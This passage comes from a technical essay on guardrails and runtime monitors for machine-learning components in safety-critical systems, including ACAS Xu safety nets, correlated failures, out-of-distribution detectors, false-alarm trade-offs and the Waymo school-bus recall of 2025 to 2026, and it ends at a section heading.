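A reviewer who has minutes instead of seconds can use knowledge that no sensor supplies, such as a patient's history or the meaning of a police officer's gesture. But the reviewer's answer is still a judgement and can be wrong, as when a remote assistant gave a Waymo robotaxi the wrong answer in Austin. Reviewers give a more independent answer for comparison if they record it before seeing the software's output. A radiologist who sees the software's "clear" before looking at the scan may search it less carefully.

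### A table too large to carry

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a well-studied case in which the ground truth covers the whole domain but is too large to store on the aircraft. Once a second, the system selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers calculated in advance a penalty for each advisory in each possible encounter and stored the results in lookup tables, which serve as the ground truth. The system looks up the current encounter and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty.

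An encounter has six measurements, namely the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of values stored for each, which multiply to

$$41 \times 39 \times 39 \times 12 \times 12 \times 10 \approx 90 \text{ million}$$

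encounters. There is one such table for each possible previous advisory, and each takes up 944 MB, so the five together need about 4.7 GB. By comparison, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a current flight-management computer with 512 MB of memory.

Researchers at Stanford therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables, which cut the memory needed from 4 GB to 3 MB, according to Pagetti (2023). Boniol and colleagues tested five of the networks and found that they were less accurate when a turn was needed, which is when errors are most dangerous. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 percent of the encounters where its output is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where its output is a turn. Most encounters need no turn, so an overall accuracy figure hides this difference. In *Neural Network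 Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found the system unsafe.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but added the parts of the table that they get wrong. Before flight, software divides the possible encounters into boxes whose edges are the table's stored values. For each box, it works out every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside. The box passes if

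$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(\text{box}) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(\text{box})$$

The network must never give an advisory that the table doesn't give somewhere in the same box. A fast verification tool called DeepPoly first calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs but may be wider than necessary, so it can prove that a box passes but not that it fails. Two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet, then check the undecided boxes. Boxes that still don't pass go into a list, called the safety net, with their table entries. In flight, a check module tests whether the current encounter falls in a listed box. If it does, the system uses the table entry, and otherwise it uses the network.

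Unlike the switches that limit commands, this monitor doesn't have to judge the network's output during flight, because engineers have already found the places where they can't trust it. They must rebuild the list of those places whenever they retrain the network, since the retrained network makes errors in new places.

The proof covered only a small part of the problem. If all five remaining measurements were allowed to vary, there would be about 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which they regarded as the worst case most of the time, and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero. That left 304,000 boxes, which still took the slower tools two to three days. At the same rate, the full set would take more than 600 years.

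For one of their networks, the safety net took up 4.1 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 170 boxes, or 0.06 percent of the slice. Christensen and colleagues give 162 kB for what appears to be the same network, which would be about 6,750 boxes, or 2.2 percent. On either figure, the network passed in at least 97 percent of the boxes, and the safety net is far smaller than the table. Christensen and colleagues also report only about 95 percent agreement between the network and the table. One likely reason for the difference is that the box test is lenient where two advisories meet. If the table gives "weak left" at one corner of a box and "strong left" at another, the network is allowed to give either advisory anywhere inside the box.

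Christensen and colleagues avoided that leniency by testing every stored encounter individually. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance, and stored the correct advisory for each encounter that a network got wrong.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored encounters | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
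| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The vertical networks make errors on only 2.23 percent of encounters, but the list of exceptions has more than 800,000 entries and takes up over 99 percent of the memory. A more compact file format would shrink the total to an estimated 20 MiB. A worse network would need a longer list, but the combined system would still match the table at every stored encounter. There is no such proof for encounters between the stored ones, because the system rounds each real encounter to the nearest stored one. The sizes also don't apply to the real ACAS Xu. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full system would have about 1.2 billion encounters, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS.

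Boniol and colleagues have since avoided the need for networks by storing the advisories as binary decision diagrams, which find the advisory for an encounter through a series of yes-or-no tests and store identical branches only once. Neighbouring encounters usually get the same advisory, so many branches merge. Each 944 MB table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, about 12 MB for all five, with no errors at the stored points. If the system needs only the advisories at those points, it doesn't need a learned component or a guardrail to check one.

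However, the diagrams keep only the winning advisory, and ACAS Xu needs the costs of all five advisories to deal with several aircraft at once. Christensen and colleagues' networks also discard the costs, so they have no advantage here. A network that learns the costs might have one, but a safety net that checks only the winning advisory would not verify the other costs.

The exact copy also let researchers test the table itself. They had expected the system to have ten properties, but four of these failed in at least one of the five tables. Some of the four had earlier passed on the small set of networks that researchers had checked. A safety net guarantees agreement with the table, so it reproduces any mistakes in the table. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues instead compared a network with the regions where each advisory can safely be given, which tests whether the manoeuvre is safe rather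 than whether it matches the table's choice.

### When the component and its check fail together

Even a correct source of truth is little use if it fails at the same moments as the component. Suppose a component gives a wrong output in 0.001 of encounters and its guardrail fails in 0.01. If the failures are independent, both happen in

$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

of encounters, or one in 100,000. With a correlation $\rho$ between the failures, the probability is

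$$P(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. For a correlation of 0.1, this gives

$$0.00001 + 0.1 \times 0.00314 \approx 0.00032$$

or about one in 3,100, some thirty times as often. A correlation of 0.1 sounds weak, but with these rates it can't be higher than about 0.31, the value at which the guardrail misses every error. At 0.1 it already misses 32 percent of the component's errors instead of 1 percent.

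Lowering the guardrail's average failure rate helps less when failures are correlated. If engineers cut that rate tenfold, to 0.001, and the correlation stays at 0.1, the joint failure rate falls only threefold, to about 0.0001. It would fall tenfold if the failures were independent.

A common cause is enough to make the failures of the two pieces of software correlate, even with no connection between them. In this invented example, fog makes both a camera-based recogniser and a lidar-based guardrail perform worse, but their failures are independent within each kind of weather.

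| Weather | Share of driving | Recogniser fails | Guardrail fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Clear | 99% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.0002% |
| All driving | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.03% |

The overall failure rates are the same as before, and the joint failure rate is roughly the same. Nearly all joint failures occur in the 1 percent of driving that takes place in fog. A test team that measured the recogniser and the guardrail separately would find failure rates of 0.1 and 1 percent and could easily multiply them. A shared clock, power supply or calibration error can have the same effect as fog.

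Keeping the developers apart doesn't guarantee independence either. Butler and Finelli rejected N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that such programs fail independently, running 27 versions of one program on one million tests each. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions came from two universities and were individually extremely reliable. More than one version failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 percent confidence level.

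They limited that conclusion to the problem their programmers had solved. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment anyway, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment shows that engineers can't assume the correlation is zero, though it can't show how large the correlation will be in a braking system. Redundancy may still help. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, the guardrail catches two errors in three, which is worth having as long as nobody claims that it catches 99 in 100.

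Butler and Finelli's objection to confirming independence by experiment applies at rates like one in a billion. At the rates in these examples, engineers can usefully estimate how often the guardrail misses the component's errors by collecting known errors and counting the misses. An error rate of 0.001 yields about 100 errors in 100,000 encounters. If the guardrail misses 30 of them instead of the one expected if failures were independent, the engineers know that the failures are not independent, and they may learn why from the missed cases.

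### Models that check models

When there is no sensor, map or table to consult, a second learned model can serve as a guardrail. Ferreira and colleagues write that the level of agreement among the members of an ensemble can indicate how far to trust the result, and that the members should be good, independent and sufficiently numerous. Independence is the hardest of these requirements to meet.

Yan and colleagues' measurements of retrained image classifiers show that two models' errors can be far from independent. Two networks that differed only in their training runs were each wrong on about 30 percent of the test photographs. Both were wrong on 23.85 percent, compared with the 9.2 percent expected if their errors were independent. When one network was wrong, the other was also wrong 79 percent of the time, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.7.

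When two networks are both wrong, comparing their answers catches the error only if the answers differ. That can happen on ImageNet, which has many possible labels, but not on a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, because there is only one wrong answer. Engineers can try to make the models' errors less correlated by giving the second model different training data, a different design or a different sensor, since on these figures a different random start is not nearly enough.

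The question has become more pressing now that language models can both write and review programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using these models to produce many versions of a program from one specification, because the versions are now so cheap. Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, but dependence between versions was another, and lower costs don't reduce it. If one model writes all the versions, they may share its misunderstandings of the specification as well as any errors in the specification.

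Using a language model to check its own output has the same weakness in a stronger form, because the same weights produce both the answer and the check. A second pass can catch errors when checking is easier than answering, such as a sum that doesn't add up. But if the model has learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug, it will probably approve a prescription based on that dose. A simple program that compares the prescription with a verified dosage table would reject it, regardless of the model's confidence.

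## Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and the cost of false alarms

A guardrail often can't directly check a recogniser's report that no pedestrian is ahead, because the report isn't a command with a limit and no map or table lists the people on a road. A monitor can still assess whether the recogniser is likely to be right by testing the conditions in which the camera took the image, comparing the image with the training data, or using the network's own uncertainty. This evidence is indirect, so the monitor also raises false alarms.

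### Checks on measured conditions

A domain monitor compares sensor measurements with the limits of the operating domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the German Aerospace Center for air taxis. The aircraft has to abort its landing if a learned detector finds anyone at the landing site in images from the onboard camera. The researchers set narrower limits for the detector than for the aircraft, based on the available training data and their own judgement.

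| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

A person covers fewer pixels when the aircraft flies higher. Speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes the angle at which people appear. The monitor also checks that the aircraft stays over the airfield, because trees, streets and cars would make the images harder to process.

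*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that most domain monitors consist of explicit rules like these, which engineers can verify and certify. But the rules need a reliable measurement of each condition. The National Academies committee gives the example of a driver-assistance system that may operate only on freeways, by day and in good weather. GPS can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but detecting fog may take computer vision, which makes errors of its own.

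### Comparing an image with the training data

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. The simplest kind compares a few statistics of each image. Torens and colleagues use brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is low when an image has little contrast:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$. An image with a single grey value has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 values equally has an entropy of 8. The monitor rejects an image if one of its statistics falls in a range that was rare in training.

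Checking each statistic separately can miss an unusual combination, so the researchers also calculate the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The list $x$ contains the image's statistics, $\mu$ contains their averages over the training images, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. Suppose brightness and the number of edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images, so bright images nearly always have many edges. An image two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, but an image two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in edges has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

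The team tested the monitors in October 2022 on a six-rotor drone at Cochstedt airport, with mannequins in place of people. They flew the same route twelve times, varying the height, speed, camera angle and positions of the mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. For the last flight they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. They conclude that domain monitoring can support both performance and safety. The flights show that such monitors can run on board, but a single airfield with a plain background does not represent a city well. This application also tolerates rejected images unusually well, because a drone can hover for a few seconds and take more pictures.

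Engineers can also train a network to make the comparison. SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. The monitor measures the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Because the autoencoder was trained only on the training images, it should rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately. SMIRK rejects an image if the difference exceeds 0.004.

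Because a network learns only the features that its training requires, it can miss novelty in respects that never varied in the training data. In a simplified case, a network converts an image $x$ into internal signals $Wx$. If the training images never varied in some direction $v$, training may leave $Wv = 0$, and then

$$W(x + c\,v) = Wx + c\,Wv = Wx$$

for any amount of change $c$. If outline alone separated pedestrians from cars in training, for example, a cardboard figure and a living person may produce the same signals. Developers respond by training on more varied data, but they can't guarantee that the data vary in every direction that will matter.

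### Confidence and predicted errors

A classifier already produces numbers that look like a measure of trust. It calculates a raw score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1 even when no class fits. Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs. Suppose the network knows only vehicles and pedestrians, and the dog scores 1 as a vehicle and −3 as a pedestrian. The network gives "vehicle" a probability of 98 percent. A real car with scores of 6 and 2 gets the same 98 percent, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A monitor can instead use the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, called an energy score, which is about 6 for the car and 1 for the dog.

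Practitioners find it hard to turn such numbers into a safety requirement. A functional safety manager told Heyn and colleagues, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

Confidence scores also can't flag an object that a detector has missed. The detector scores only the boxes it draws, so a missed pedestrian gets no score. Engineers can train a second model to predict such errors from the first model's inputs or internal signals. Dario and colleagues mention one by Rahman and colleagues that looks for traffic signs a detector has missed. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a learned monitor that uses a sequence of observations to predict whether a system is about to leave its operating domain, without access to the main model's internals.

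A monitor with access to the model's internals can check whether the model used the right evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the model normally relies on are absent. An image can look ordinary and produce a confident answer without activating those features.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

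A detector of unfamiliar inputs catches errors only to the extent that the model fails on unfamiliar inputs and succeeds on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that neither can be assumed. In one of their examples, a network correctly classified 93.7 percent of a standard set of small photographs. When they brightened the photographs in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first level of brightening would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

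To test the other half, they gave two types of network a perfect detector, which they could simulate because they knew which test images they had added to the original dataset. They added images in 27 ways, including objects from unknown classes, blur, and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. When the added images showed objects from unknown classes, the perfect detector typically still missed more than 7 percent of the networks' errors, because the networks also misclassified familiar images. With the other additions, it missed a larger share.

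The 7 percent figure also depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3 percent of familiar inputs and on every input from an unknown class. If half of 20,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94 percent. If only 1 percent of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it catches 100 of about 724 errors, or 14 percent. In ordinary use, where most inputs are familiar, even a perfect detector could miss most of the errors.

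Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard. The choice of standard affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, one caught the largest share of errors and a different one caught the largest share of unfamiliar images.

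If engineers use all of a network's training images as examples of safe inputs, they teach the monitor to accept images like the ones the network misclassifies. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that one monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no extra false alarms. Like the ACAS Xu safety net, a monitor built this way fits only one version of the model.

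### Ghost braking against missed pedestrians

SMIRK illustrates the possible drawbacks of checking for unfamiliar images. Borg and colleagues tested the recogniser, with and without the autoencoder, on simulated images that its developers had never seen. Nearly all of them showed a pedestrian, and the rest included simple shapes such as pyramids, which should not trigger braking.

| | Without the check | With the check |
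|---|---|---|
| False reports within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |

The check rejected every simple shape, as its designers intended. It also cancelled 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, where a car has the least room to stop. Of these, 2,546 were of men, 203 of children and 13 of women, although the test contained about the same number of images of each group. The team had reserved its figures of children for this test, yet the check rejected far more images of men, so the inputs an autoencoder flags as unfamiliar may not be the ones a person would expect.

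An earlier test on the developers' own test images showed little sign of this problem. The check cancelled only 20 correct detections within 80 metres and removed 431 of 444 false reports. Engineers can therefore badly underestimate false alarms if they measure them only on images similar to the training data.

Whether the check is worthwhile also depends on how often the car meets objects that aren't pedestrians. Without the check, the recogniser falsely reported a pedestrian in about 7 percent of the images that showed none. The check removed these false reports but also cancelled 1.4 percent of correct detections. At those rates, it prevents more false reports than it cancels correct detections if the car meets more than about one non-pedestrian object for every five pedestrians. This comparison treats a false report and a cancelled detection as equally harmful, which they may not be.

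The cancelled detections also came in clusters. With the check, SMIRK missed 2 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4 percent of runs of five images would contain two or more misses, but the measured rate was 2.3 percent. That is within the 3 percent limit in Borg and colleagues' table of results but above the 1 percent limit in their written requirement.

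Under SMIRK's rules, one false alarm can be permanent, because once the check rejects an object, the system ignores it even if later images look normal. Borg and colleagues could justify this rule because their tiny operating domain never contains more than one object. They also switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

In simulated driving, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, though in two of them the person was so close that the car still hit them. It did not brake in any of the other 13, which had a shape instead of a pedestrian. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes and again got successful results. Even if the repeats count as independent trials, by the $3/p$ rule the 50 runs with a pedestrian show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6 percent of cases. The 26 runs with a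 shape show only that ghost braking occurs in fewer than about 12 percent.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared different kinds of monitor on the same task, finding the runway in images taken during a landing approach. They trained a small detector on 6,410 simulated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector made an error in 20.2 percent of the test images, partly because they set a strict standard for the position of the box it drew around the runway.

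The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. It could not check for fog or rain, which the intended domain also excluded, because the dataset contained no weather records. A second monitor, following Torens and colleagues, compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. A third checked the internal signals behind each reported runway and rejected signals outside the ranges seen for correct detections in training. The first three columns of figures are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

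| Monitor | Errors caught (%) | Errors missed (%) | Correct outputs rejected (%) | Alarms that were real errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Domain limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Internal signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together the monitors caught 48 percent of the errors, and since each caught mostly different ones, Dario and colleagues regard them as complementary. But the three monitors also rejected 40.8 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught the same percentage of the errors. The error rate among the images they accepted was 17.7 percent, not much better than the 20.2 percent for all images. The monitors of domain limits and image statistics did little better than chance on these images. The monitor of internal signals did best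 relative to the number of images it rejected, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 11 percent of the images.

The results changed when the researchers damaged the images with noise, blur, fog or extra brightness. Even at the lowest level of noise, the monitor based on image statistics rejected practically every image. It caught all the errors, which occurred on 32 percent of the images, but also discarded the correct outputs on the other 68 percent. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. The same monitor mostly missed frosted-glass blur, apparently because the blur did not change the four statistics much. At medium severity, the detector was wrong on 38.6 percent of the images, and the monitor caught the error on only 6 percent of all images.

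The monitor of internal signals performed poorly on damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6 percent of the images, and the monitor caught less than 5 percentage points of these errors. One likely reason is that it examines the signals behind reported runways, so it has nothing to examine when the detector reports none. A pedestrian monitor of the same design would have the same trouble when the detector reports no pedestrian. Dario and colleagues conclude that all these monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

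### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms outnumber real ones when errors are rare, even if the monitor is good. Suppose a component makes one error in 1,000 inputs, and a monitor catches 95 percent of errors and rejects 1 percent of correct outputs. The share of alarms that are real errors is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 percent. In a million inputs, the monitor catches 950 of the 1,000 errors and raises 9,990 false alarms. A camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

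Improving the component makes this ratio worse. If a dataset update cuts the component's error rate to one in 10,000 and the monitor stays the same, the monitor raises nearly as many alarms as before, but fewer than 1 percent of them are real. Engineers who retrain a component therefore need to reconsider the monitor's threshold as well as test whether the monitor still works.

Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed errors, and vice versa. In the next table, the monitor gives each output an anomaly score. The scores for correct outputs and for errors follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the example above. All the figures are invented and refer to a million inputs with 1,000 errors.

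| Correct outputs rejected | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 99,900 | 1% |
| 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 189 | 999 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 86% |

The third row has 8,991 fewer false alarms than the second but 139 more missed errors, or about 65 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Accepting 65 false alarms to catch one more error may be acceptable if each one makes a drone hover for a few seconds, but if each one makes a car brake hard on a motorway, they may cause more harm than the miss would. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold according to how harmful the fallback is.

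*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that engineers can measure false alarms on ordinary data, but can't measure what share of out-of-scope inputs a detector catches, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. The paper makes an exception for simple checks of known conditions. If half of out-of-scope use consists of driving a car outside Germany, and a location check detects 99 percent of that, the check catches at least 49.5 percent of out-of-scope use. This estimate depends on the guess that foreign driving makes up half.

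### Delaying or disabling the brakes

Designers who can't remove false alarms sometimes make the system wait before acting on any alarm, as Uber did with the one-second braking delay in its Tempe car. Waiting filters out brief glitches, but a shadow or poster that causes one false alarm will usually cause another right after it.

The delay applies to real hazards as well. During the one-second wait, a car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres, nearly as far as the 22 metres or so that the car in Tempe needed to stop from that speed. The system could have braked gently while it waited. The National Academies committee recommends this kind of hedging, and says a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches. If a car at 45 mph brakes at 3 m/s² during the one-second wait and fully afterwards, it stops in under 35 metres instead of 42. If the alarm turns out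 to be false, the car has lost about 7 mph.

Switching off Volvo's factory braking system prevented it from braking at all, whether or not braking was needed. The two design choices left the distracted operator as the only protection during that second. A guardrail against false alarms is safe only if something else protects against the real hazards it causes the system to ignore.

Unneeded braking is a problem in ordinary cars too. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The rate can't be calculated from complaints, since many drivers never report an event and some may misjudge what happened. But even a rare fault adds up across a fleet. Suppose a car brakes without cause once in 100,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 20,000 kilometres a year would experience this about once in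 five years, while a fleet of 416,000 cars, each driven that distance, would brake without cause about 83,000 times a year.

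## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo designed its driverless taxis to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In autumn 2025, after a software release, some taxis stopped for school buses but drove on before the buses had switched off their signals. Waymo installed a fix within weeks, but its taxis kept passing stopped school buses. The public record is unusually detailed because cameras on the buses filmed many of the incidents and two federal agencies investigated.

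According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus while children get on or off.

### From an Atlanta video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away along the other side past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a bus, and on 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week,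 so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own bus footage. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's drivers had not reported any problem, but the footage showed Waymo cars passing buses from the first week of classes in August.

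Waymo's engineers identified a fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 20 November, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo that it now knew of 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 occurred after 5 November, when Waymo had written to reassure the district that updates were in place. The district took these five as proof that the updates were not working, but some of the cars may still have been running the old software, because Waymo did not finish the installation until 17 November.

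Installation delays can't explain an incident on 1 December. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, cited it as a sign that the changes had not solved the problem. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had e-mailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall for it.

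Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, counts the recall as a second failed attempt at a fix. The filing doesn't support this, because the only fix it describes is the November update.

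### What the fix changed

Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The older feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

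This was a regression, much like the one in the expense-receipt example. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, about a week after the wide deployment. The earlier, smaller deployment apparently did not reveal the fault.

The November update stops the system from prioritizing clearing the way over remaining stopped for a school bus. Waymo adds that the update includes other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, but does not describe them.

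Waymo does not state in the filing whether its engineers retrained a model, wrote a rule or did both, and the form's "Description of the cause" section is blank. Both methods are plausible, because developers often use learned components to predict what other road users will do, and an order of priority between two behaviours is easy to write as a rule. On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked for a detailed description of every relevant change since March 2020, which should cover this one. Without that description, the later violations are not evidence for or against retraining as a remedy.

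Koopman suggests that Waymo may have moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which a learned system handles the whole task from sensor data to driving. He has long predicted that such systems will do well in ordinary traffic but be hard to correct in rare situations. He presents the link between this possible change and the school bus incidents as speculation, and the recall report neither confirms nor rules it out.

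The fault also seems to explain only some of the incidents. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, starting in August, before the wide deployment. Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Not every violation leads to a citation, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the dates suggest that some incidents had another cause. Koopman's reading of the videos suggests the same, since he observes that many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the fault in the recall concerns cars that had stopped or were stopping.

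### Seven buses in a car park

Waymo also collected new data. The school district lent it a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a session of about four hours. In a January statement that Koopman quotes, the company described this as a joint collection of "various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing what it had learned.

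Different makes of bus may have lights that differ in shape, brightness and flashing pattern, and the session would help to cover more of these variations. But two cars and seven parked buses can't supply much variety in weather, traffic or viewing distance, and the recordings don't test how the car responds once it has recognised the lights. Waymo has not said whether it used the recordings to train a model, to test one or for both. A district official said that two or three more violations followed the session. These violations do not show that the data were useless, because Waymo may not yet have released software that used them.

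### The remote assistant's answer

Another violation occurred on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way correctly stopped at first, before any other vehicle did.

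Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car had meanwhile sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the driving system but does not steer the car. After a fourth car passed the bus, the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

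The NTSB has not yet explained why the human assistant answered wrongly. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus was inactive. The human check made the outcome worse, because the car had already stopped and could legally have stayed there.

The check let one wrong answer from the assistant override a safe state. Waymo could instead keep the car stopped until the bus moves off, whatever the assistant answers. Koopman suggests a similar rule, treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading or unloading. Under that rule, the car would not have needed to ask the assistant. But it would sometimes wait behind a bus that had broken down or parked, so Waymo would need another way to release the car in those cases.

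This incident also had a different immediate cause from the one described in the recall. The car drove on because a person told it that the signals were off, and the NTSB does not mention any decision to clear the way for the bus. The November update could have worked as intended without preventing this violation. In its December request, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

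Two days later, Austin reported a violation involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. By the end of the month, Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

### The restriction that Waymo declined

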